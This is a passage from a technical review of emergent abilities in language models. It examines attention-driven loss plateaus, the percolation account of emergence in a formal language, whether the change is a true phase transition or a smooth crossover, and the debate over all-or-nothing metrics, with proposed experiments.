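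Length must matter as well as the number of candidates. There are fewer ways to choose two positions out of 32 (496) than three out of 16, yet the task with 32 positions was much harder. Length also mattered in another task, where each cell in a row changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. This pattern is very simple, but the plateau still lengthened as the row grew, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. Longer rows also meant fewer examples per batch, which could have slowed learning, but with the attention nudge the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at any length.

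Adding attention heads helped on both tasks. If each head is a separate chance of finding the pattern, larger models should find it sooner and more reliably, as the Pythia models did. Unlike the entity-property graph, the attention account can therefore explain the effect of model size.

### A plateau followed by a jump

Zucchet and colleagues worked out how such a plateau arises in a model simple enough to analyse. Its input is a sequence of T tokens, each a list of d random numbers. The correct output is W\*x, where x is the last token and W\* is a fixed table of numbers. The model has to learn two things, where to look and what to do with the token it finds there. It computes

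output = W · (α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_T x_T)

where the α's are attention weights that add up to 1, and W is the model's own attempt at W\*. At the start every α is 1/T and W is zero.

Two numbers then describe the progress of training. One is w, which measures how much of W\* the model has learned. The other is Δa, the amount by which the attention score of the last token exceeds the scores of the others. Near the start they follow

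dw/dt = λ(1 + Δa)

dΔa/dt = λw

with λ = 1/(√d · T). While w is zero, Δa doesn't grow, because looking at the right token brings no benefit until the model can do something useful with it. Meanwhile w grows slowly, because the right token makes up only 1/T of what the model takes in. The solution is w = sinh(λt) and Δa = cosh(λt) − 1, so when w has reached 0.1, Δa is still only 0.005. After that each speeds up the other. More attention gives a clearer signal for learning W, and a better W gives a stronger reason to attend, until the loss suddenly drops.

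These equations hold only near the start, but they suggest that the plateau should last about √d · T, apart from a logarithmic factor. Simulations of the toy model agree. In full Transformers the timing also follows power laws, but with quite different exponents:

| Model and task | Length of the plateau grows as |
|---|---|
| Toy model | T^0.99 · d^0.49 |
| Two-layer Transformer, similar task | T^0.80 · d^1.29 |
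| Transformer, recalling one of several pairs | (number of pairs)^2.25 · (vocabulary size)^0.79 |

In the recall task, the model sees a list of paired tokens, followed by the first token of one pair, and must give the second. Vocabulary size corresponds roughly to d. The toy model's exponent of 0.49 resembles the square-root rule for properties, even though the toy model involves no graph. But the Transformers' exponents depend on the task, the architecture and the optimiser, so this theory does not predict the exponent for the formal language.

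Repetition shortens the plateau in two ways. If the relevant token appears B times in a sequence, it initially gets B times as much attention, and the plateau is B times shorter. Repetition can also occur across training examples, when one particular token appears in the relevant position in a share p of them. The model quickly learns what to do with this token, which increases attention to the right position and speeds up learning about all other tokens. The plateau then shrinks by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is about four when d = 64 and p = 0.5.

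In the recall task, repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times as fast, and repetition across examples made it up to twice as fast. Too much repetition led to overfitting. Some models learned to pick the most frequent value in the list, which fails when nothing repeats.

Percolation predicts nearly the opposite effect for repetition across examples. A repeated pair adds no new link, so with many repeats in the stream, the graph should connect later and the ability should appear later. An experimenter could test this in the formal language by making a few descriptors much more common while keeping the total number of sentences the same. The test would be less clear if a link needs several examples to form, because repetition could then help percolation too.

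The toy model starts from fixed values and follows the average gradient, so it has no randomness. It can explain why a plateau is long but not why its length varies between seeds.

### Little variation in the formal language

Lubana and colleagues' runs look far more regular than the Pythia runs. They plotted three individual seeds in the base setting, three with 1,800 entities and three with two classes, and found the transitions "in a similar range" each time. Nine runs are not many, since even if 28% of all runs were badly delayed, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in the sample. The orderly shift of the curves across 16 languages is better evidence of regularity, because large random delays would have blurred it.

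Percolation predicts this regularity, but an easy search would produce it too. Sentences in the formal language have about ten tokens, so there are few positions to search. The descriptive score also averages over ten classes. If the model learned each class suddenly, at its own random time, the average would still rise gradually, as it does. Plotting the score separately for each class would show whether the model learns them suddenly.

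The attention account also has difficulty explaining why emergence is delayed when the language has more descriptors. Adding descriptors neither lengthens the sentences nor moves the subject, so the attention pattern the model must find stays the same. If attention were the only bottleneck, the delay would have to come from the other half of the feedback loop, in which the model learns what to do with the subject once it attends to it. The published attention maps also give the account little support, because attention to the subject increases only long after the score has begun to climb.

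### Earliest possible time and actual time

The two accounts are compatible if the data determine only the earliest time an ability can appear and optimisation determines when it does appear, as the results on community detection suggested. The 16-bit task is a clear example because the data contain the answer long before the network learns it.

Both influences also affect the formation of induction heads, which copy from earlier in the prompt. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that batch size, a training choice, affects when they form. But the heads did not form within 1 billion tokens when only 30% of the text chunks contained naturally repeated word pairs, or when the model could see at most 16 tokens at a time.

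In the formal language, the giant components form so early that, under this compromise, optimisation would account for nearly all of the delay and for the square-root scaling. The scaling would then no longer be evidence for percolation.

An experiment could separate the effects of the initial parameters and the data stream by training every combination of ten sets of initial parameters and ten data streams, for a total of 100 runs. At the published speed of about 12 hours for 100,000 iterations, stopping each run at 20,000 iterations would let one machine finish in about ten days. Comparing runs that differ in only one of the two factors would show how much that factor matters. According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2020 study by Dodge and others made this kind of comparison for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, and found that both factors contributed equally.

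Ordinary random streams would be too similar to test the effect of connectivity, so some should be designed to connect late. The training program could hold back new entity-descriptor pairs and repeat old ones so that the giant components form only at iteration 20,000, then continue training well past that point. If connectivity determines when the ability appears, that should happen soon after iteration 20,000 in every run. If connectivity determines only the earliest time the ability can appear, the ability should never appear before iteration 20,000, and the further delay should vary with the initial parameters.

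Researchers could also transplant attention patterns in models trained on the formal language, as Baherwani and colleagues did in Pythia. At iteration 5,000, the data are already well connected, but the descriptive score is still on its plateau. If imposing the attention patterns from iteration 50,000 raised the score at once, the model would already have learned which descriptors belong together and would have lacked only the right attention patterns. If the score stayed low, the delay would come from learning the classes themselves.

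## Phase transition or smooth crossover?

The percolation account concerns how abruptly capabilities emerge as well as when. Lubana and colleagues classify the joining of clusters in their graph as a second-order phase transition, which is correct for an infinitely large random graph. This doesn't establish that a network trained on such a graph also goes through a phase transition. A steep or bent learning curve doesn't establish it either, because at any single size a smooth crossover can look the same.

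### What a true transition requires

A continuous transition, the kind that percolation predicts, has five features:

1. **Order parameter.** Some measurable quantity is zero in one phase and grows in the other.
2. **Singularity.** In the limit of infinite size, the curve of that quantity has a corner.
3. **Shrinking width.** In finite systems the corner is rounded, but over a range that narrows as the system grows.
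4. **Diverging fluctuations.** Near the critical point, the system responds ever more strongly to small disturbances. In percolation, the average size of the finite clusters measures this response, as *Theory of continuum percolation I. General formalism* derives.
5. **Shared exponents.** The powers that describe the behaviour near the critical point are the same in systems that differ in their details.

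The simple random graph has all five, so it can serve as a benchmark. When the mean degree is 1 − ε, slightly below the threshold of 1, the largest clusters have about 1/ε² nodes, apart from a logarithmic factor. When it is 1 + ε, slightly above the threshold, the giant component has about 2εn nodes. It stands out from the other clusters only if 2εn is much larger than 1/ε². The two sizes become comparable when ε is about n^(−1/3), and both are then about n^(2/3).

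This gives the critical window and the size of the largest cluster inside it. *The probability of unusually large components in the near-critical Erdős-Rényi graph* (2016) states both precisely. A random node belongs to the largest cluster with probability about n^(−1/3), so the cluster around a random node has about n^(1/3) nodes on average. The figures below omit constant factors.

| Nodes | Width of the window in mean degree | Largest cluster at the threshold | Its share of all nodes | Average cluster around a random node |
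|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 |

As the graph grows, the window narrows toward zero width and the average cluster size grows without limit. Nachmias and Peres point out in *Component sizes of the random graph outside the scaling window* that the largest cluster inside the window has no typical size. Two graphs built in the same way can have largest clusters of quite different sizes, however many nodes the graphs have. Outside the window, the largest clusters are nearly the same size.

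Many other graphs share these exponents. *Critical percolation on random regular graphs* (2007) proves the same window width for graphs in which every node starts with the same number of links. *Critical window for the configuration model* (2016) extends the result to graphs whose nodes start with different numbers of links, provided that the number of links per node has a finite third moment.

*The critical percolation window in growing random graphs* (2025) describes an exception in graphs that gain nodes over time. Their critical window has a width of order 1/(log n)², and the largest cluster at the threshold has only about √n nodes. Going from a million to a billion nodes narrows the window tenfold in the simple random graph but only about twofold in a growing one. If the facts in ordinary text connect like a growing graph, the sharpening of the transition would be very hard to observe.

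Do, Erde and colleagues (2021), in *Component behaviour and excess of random bipartite graphs near the critical point*, found that bipartite graphs also follow the n^(−1/3) rule, but they considered only graphs with two sides of equal size. For a class in the formal language, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the same comparison of cluster sizes gives a rough window of 13% on either side of the threshold. That is about 350 to 450 links, or iterations 110 to 142. The descriptive score climbs from iteration 10,000 until training ends at iteration 100,000, so the graph's finite size does not explain why the climb is so gradual.

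### How percolation can become a crossover

A finite graph only rounds the corner in the curve at the percolation threshold, but other changes to the model remove it even in an infinite graph. One is a fixed limit on the number of inference steps, because the share of pairs within reach then grows smoothly, as a power of the number of links. Prior knowledge could have the same effect.

Suppose that the graph has an extra hub, and that each node has h links to it on average. Physicists call this a ghost field. A node lies outside the connected part only if none of its ordinary links leads in and it has no link to the hub. With mean degree c and connected share y, the equation for the giant component becomes

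1 − y = e^(−(cy + h))

This is the ordinary case of a formula that Moukarzel, in *Rigidity percolation in a field*, derives for a wider family of models. If h is above zero, y is above zero at every mean degree, and the curve has no corner anywhere. Solving the equation gives these shares:

| Mean degree | No hub | h = 0.01 | h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 7% | 32% |
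| 1 | 0% | 13% | 38% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 24% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 59% | 67% |

With h = 0.01, about 1% of the nodes have a link to the hub, yet 13% are connected to it at the old threshold, because each hub link brings in the whole cluster around its node and clusters are large at the threshold. For small h, the share of nodes connected to the hub at the threshold is about √(2h), so four times as many hub links connect twice as many nodes.

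The hub has the same effect as the steady magnetic field that turns the transition in iron into a crossover. *Correlated Percolation* (2016) describes the field as a link between each atomic magnet and a single "ghost" site, which can easily connect two distant magnets.

In a language model, the hub could represent knowledge that lets the model guess without a path. *Plumber* ends like *teacher* and *lawyer*, so a model could treat it as a word for a person before any training sentence had linked it to a property. Random guessing adds the same amount to the score at every stage, such as the 10% baseline in the formal language, so it leaves a corner intact. But a clue about one noun also helps with everything already connected to that noun, so its effect grows with the clusters.

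The formal language is a good place to look for a sharp transition because its words are arbitrary numbered tokens that contain no such clues. A model trained on ordinary text would probably show a smooth crossover even if percolation were the right explanation.

Links between communities act in a similar way. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Resilience of networks with community structure*, studied two randomly linked communities in which only a fraction r of the nodes had links to the other community. For any r above zero, the single community's transition disappeared, and the giant component at its old threshold grew as √r. The exponents obeyed the same relation as those of magnets, and two co-authorship networks gave values consistent with the theory. The analogy with a field is imperfect because the coupled network still has its own threshold at a lower density.

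Concept classes are communities in this sense. Ordinary text contains some links between them, such as a mention of a walking telephone. These links would smooth the transition and also support wrong inferences.

Even a very weak hub can have a larger effect than finite size. At the threshold, the hub connects about √(2h) of the nodes, while chance alone produces a cluster containing about n^(−1/3) of them. The hub dominates once h exceeds about n^(−2/3), or roughly 100 hub links in a graph of a million nodes. For the same reason, recovering the sharp transition requires letting the system grow to infinity before reducing the field to zero.

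An experimenter could test percolation by using a class label as a hub. Some entities would appear with the label in a version of the formal language that keeps the number of links near the threshold. Quadrupling the share of labelled entities should then double the share of nodes connected at the threshold and quadruple the share of connected pairs.

### A continuous theory and a discontinuous definition

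Lubana and colleagues define emergence by a discontinuous improvement, although their percolation theory is continuous. Their preprint had asked only for a nonlinear one.

The stronger wording suits the paper's physical example better than its theory. Lubana and colleagues introduce emergence with a substance that changes between solid, liquid and gas, and say that its density jumps when it goes from liquid to gas. Boiling and ordinary freezing are first-order transitions, unlike percolation.

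The measured curves fit neither description exactly. The paper reports "a sudden change of slope" in the descriptive score, which sounds like the corner in the curve for nodes. But the score should follow the share of connected pairs more closely, and that share reaches only 2% at 10% above the threshold. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100,000 iterations, that first 10% takes up less than 1% of the length, so the plots can't show whether the curve has a corner or such a gentle start.

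Lubana and colleagues also say that, after the transition, the connected component grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of links, as the descriptive score does with the logarithm of iterations. The giant-component equations partly support this. The share of connected pairs in a class is 18% at 1.5 times the threshold, 33% at twice and 67% at five times, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. But this is weak evidence, because many learning curves are nearly straight on such an axis for a while.

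A better definition would require the improvement to sharpen towards a corner or a jump as the task and the network grow. This would include both second-order and first-order transitions but exclude curves that are merely steep, and experimenters would know what to measure.

### Do harsh metrics create the jumps?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that emergence can be explained without a transition, because a model can improve smoothly on every token while an all-or-nothing score makes the improvement look sudden.

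Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the loss on each token halves every time the model becomes ten times larger. If every token is equally hard, the chance of getting one right is e^(−loss), and the chance of getting all ten right is e^(−10 × loss).

| Relative model size | Loss per token | Average tokens right out of ten | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 6.7 | 2% |
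| 100 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 61% |

A researcher who gave credit only for perfect answers would find almost no ability in the two smallest models and strong ability in the largest, but counting correct tokens shows steady improvement as the models get larger.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the unpredictability of emergent abilities, not the use of all-or-nothing scores. They argue that if changing the metric makes the improvement predictable, then emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense was an illusion.

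A longer answer delays the rise without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. For an answer of twenty tokens, the last column of the table would move down by exactly one row. In this example, going from 10% to 90% takes a model about 28,000 times larger, whatever the length of the answer. If the underlying power laws are smooth, all-or-nothing scoring can therefore produce a late rise, but not one that sharpens with the size of the task, as a phase transition would.

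The objection explains only part of GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, where the score rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If the loss on the answer follows a power law in model size, these scores imply an exponent of about 0.93, regardless of how many tokens the answer has. The same curve gives about 0.5% at 6 billion parameters, which agrees with the scores below 1% reported for smaller models, so a smooth law fits the jump. But total loss in the Chinchilla models fell with an exponent of only about 0.35, and scoring alone doesn't explain why the loss on addition fell so much faster.

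Some of the evidence for the objection depends on doubtful metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic with token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 needs only one edit, although it is wrong by 7,000.

The survey also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues counted emergent cases across a large benchmark. For example, four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5, below the cut-off, even though the last step looks like a jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

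### The reply from the percolation side

Lubana and colleagues call the objection credible but incomplete, and answer it in three ways.

They point first to sudden changes in continuous metrics, such as the drop in mean squared error when a Transformer learned to complete matrices. In their own experiment, the loss drops when the model learns the constraints on verbs. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports this point with two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) all stay near chance until a model's pre-training loss falls below a certain value, then improve. An even guess among four options gives a Brier score of 0.75.

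They also reject the assumption that the loss on each token follows a power law. The loss on a single token may not follow one even though the average over many tokens does. A 2024 follow-up by Schaeffer and others found discontinuous progress on some tokens. In the formal language, the losses for the separate tasks don't follow power laws either.

Finally, they argue that a metric has to reflect the structure of the task. For 10 + 11, the answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, but 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. They also tested unscrambling with per-token accuracy, which gives partial credit. Even this score improved suddenly when the model learned grammar. The later improvement, from learning type constraints, was visible only on an enlarged plot.

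The reply succeeds for the constraints on verbs, where the loss itself drops. It is weaker for the constraints on descriptors, which percolation is meant to explain, because the loss and the forgiving score change little there. The average probability of a valid descriptor is a continuous metric and its curve bends, so the scoring probably doesn't create the change. But a smooth crossover would also produce a bend.

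A smooth metric does not rule out a transition either. Moukarzel notes that in ordinary percolation the number of clusters is the counterpart of the free energy, the quantity from which physicists derive the others. In a random graph of a million nodes with a mean degree of 1.1, the giant component has appeared and holds 18% of the nodes. If every link had merged two clusters, 450,000 clusters would remain. The actual number is about 450,550, or 0.1% more. A researcher who tracked only the number of clusters would see a smooth line through the phase transition.

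The choice of metric therefore can't settle the question. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a jump in a strict metric is poor evidence of a transition, and Lubana and colleagues are right that some changes survive a better metric. Neither argument involves comparing systems of different sizes to see whether the change gets sharper as size increases.

### Transitions derived in a limit

Theorists have calculated how a few very simple networks behave in the limit of infinite size. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) studied a single attention layer that can select which tokens to combine by their positions in the sentence or by their content, which stands for their meaning. The training targets come from a fixed "teacher" that mixes both methods.

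The input tokens are lists of d random numbers, and the training set has n sentences. Cui and colleagues let n and d grow to infinity together while keeping their ratio n/d fixed. The control parameter is this ratio, the amount of data per dimension. The order parameters measure how strongly the learned weights overlap with the position codes and with the teacher's weights. In this limit the overlaps stop varying from one random training set to another, so equations give their exact values.

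The loss has one minimum where attention depends on position and another where it depends on meaning. With little data, the positional minimum is lower, but past a critical ratio the semantic minimum becomes lower. Because the best solution switches between two separate minima, the change resembles a first-order transition more than percolation. With enough data, the layer also outperforms a linear model that can use only positions.

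Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed a model that has to solve linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. They studied a limit in which prompt length and the number of different training tasks grow in proportion to the token dimension, while the number of training examples grows with its square. The model tends to memorise the training tasks when they are not diverse enough, but above a critical diversity it learns the general method and can solve new tasks. Experiments with linear attention and full Transformers supported the theory.

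This second result resembles the change that Lubana and colleagues describe, from memorised pairs to a general rule. Unlike the formal-language experiment, both results also define a limit by specifying which quantities grow and at what relative rates. Cui and colleagues argue that identifying a phase transition requires such a limit, and that real models studied in finite dimensions don't offer a convenient one. They add that theories of this kind usually match simulations closely even at moderate sizes.

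The result of Cui and colleagues describes the best solution for a fixed dataset, but gradient descent may stay in the positional minimum after it stops being the best. The result doesn't predict when a change occurs during online training. Lubana and colleagues reasonably cite both papers as evidence against the metric objection, because the transitions follow from the equations without any harsh scoring. But neither paper involves percolation, so they show that a network can have a phase transition, not that the formal-language network has one.

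### Connectivity measured inside small networks

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, looked for a connectivity transition among neurons. They trained three-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits and built a graph linking neurons whose activities were strongly correlated. Within about 100 iterations, the links multiplied, a giant component appeared, and the graph's susceptibility, a measure of its fluctuations, jumped. In small networks, most of the links then disappeared.

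The paper describes this as a second-order transition like that of a random graph, but its own results count against the claim. The transition "gradually diminishes for larger models", whereas a true transition becomes more pronounced as the system grows. In larger networks, the neurons stay connected until the end of training.

The size of the largest cluster doesn't fit either. Liu and Wang report that it grows in proportion to the number of neurons M at the transition point, and take this as a sign of a critical state. But in a random graph, the largest cluster grows only as M^(2/3) at the threshold, and in proportion to M above it. They also report that the overall strength of the correlations, the square root of the sum of their squares, grows as M^(3/2). This growth can't continue in large networks, because the strength of an M × M table of correlations can't exceed M.

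Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, tracked the words produced by a 3.6-million-parameter character-level model trained on Shakespeare. At one point early in training, the average word length and the numbers of correct and incorrect words changed together, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. They present these statistics as an answer to the metric objection, but a word counts as correct only if all its letters are right, so a smooth improvement in letter accuracy could produce a fairly sudden improvement in word accuracy. They also used only one model size, so they couldn't test whether the change sharpens as models get larger.

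### The complexity-science critique

Krakauer and colleagues doubt that the comparison with physical transitions applies to large language models. They say it is unclear whether abilities have distinct phases. They also object to treating scale like temperature, because temperature is a single number, while the "scale" of a language model stands for an enormous collection of interdependent parameters and texts. Two models of equal scale can therefore differ in many ways.

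The second objection is strong for comparisons between commercial models but weaker in the formal-language setting, where the grammar, network and optimiser stay fixed and only the number of sentences grows during a run. The percolation theory reduces this further to the number of distinct links, a control parameter as simple as temperature.

They raise another difficulty with systems that learn. Order in a magnet arises from simple parts that follow simple rules, whereas a language model takes in a great deal of structure from its data. If training "programmed" an ability into the model piece by piece, they would hardly call the ability emergent. Similarly, a program may fail until someone writes its last loop and then work at once, even though no new organisation has emerged.

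Unlike the unfinished program, percolation doesn't depend on any particular link to complete the giant component. Almost any set of random links of the right size can form one. The outcome depends on a collective property of the links, much as magnetism depends on a collective property of atoms. But the comparison still concerns the data, while Krakauer and colleagues want evidence that the inside of the network has reorganised into something simpler.

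They consider some evidence of this kind persuasive. In unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on image-recognition networks, the statistics of the learned weights changed form at the point where the test loss peaked and began to fall. The comparable test in the formal language would measure whether the representations of entities in a class suddenly move together when the descriptive score bends. The published attention maps are too coarse for this test.

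### Which requirements the formal-language result meets

| Requirement | Percolation on the random graph | The trained Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Order parameter | Share of nodes in the largest cluster | Substitutes, such as the descriptive score |
| Corner in the infinite limit | Proved | No limit defined |
| Width that shrinks with size | n^(−1/3) | Not tested |
| Diverging fluctuations | Average finite cluster grows without limit | Not tested |
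| Shared exponents | Same values for many graphs | Critical exponents not measured |

The exponent of 1/2 that Lubana and colleagues found by curve collapse describes how the position of the change depends on the number of properties. It is not one of the exponents that physicists expect different systems to share, which describe behaviour close to the critical point, such as β = 1 for the growth of the giant component.

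The same curves do give some information about the width of the change. Dividing the iterations by √|K| makes the later parts of the curves overlap, and Lubana and colleagues emphasise how consistent the curves' shape is. If the overlap is exact, the relative width stays the same as the language grows, as it would in a crossover. But this isn't evidence against percolation, because the smaller side of the graph largely determines the width of the window. With 90 entities per class, going from 1,480 to 3,880 properties should narrow the window only from about 13% to 12%. The experiment could not have detected this narrowing even if the descriptive score had measured the giant component perfectly.

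A proper test would increase entities and properties together. Having eight times as many of both would halve the width of the graph's window, and a language with two classes of that size would still have only about 30,000 entities and properties. The experimenters would also have to decide whether to enlarge the network's internal representations, now 128 numbers per token. If these stay fixed, a larger language may exceed the network's capacity, which alone could make the change more gradual.

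Measuring fluctuations between runs would require many more than three runs per setting. Near a true transition, these fluctuations should peak, and the peak should narrow in larger languages. At iteration 10,000, nearly every node is in the giant component, so the graph hardly varies between runs. A peak at that point would be evidence of a transition in how the network learns, separate from the one in its data.
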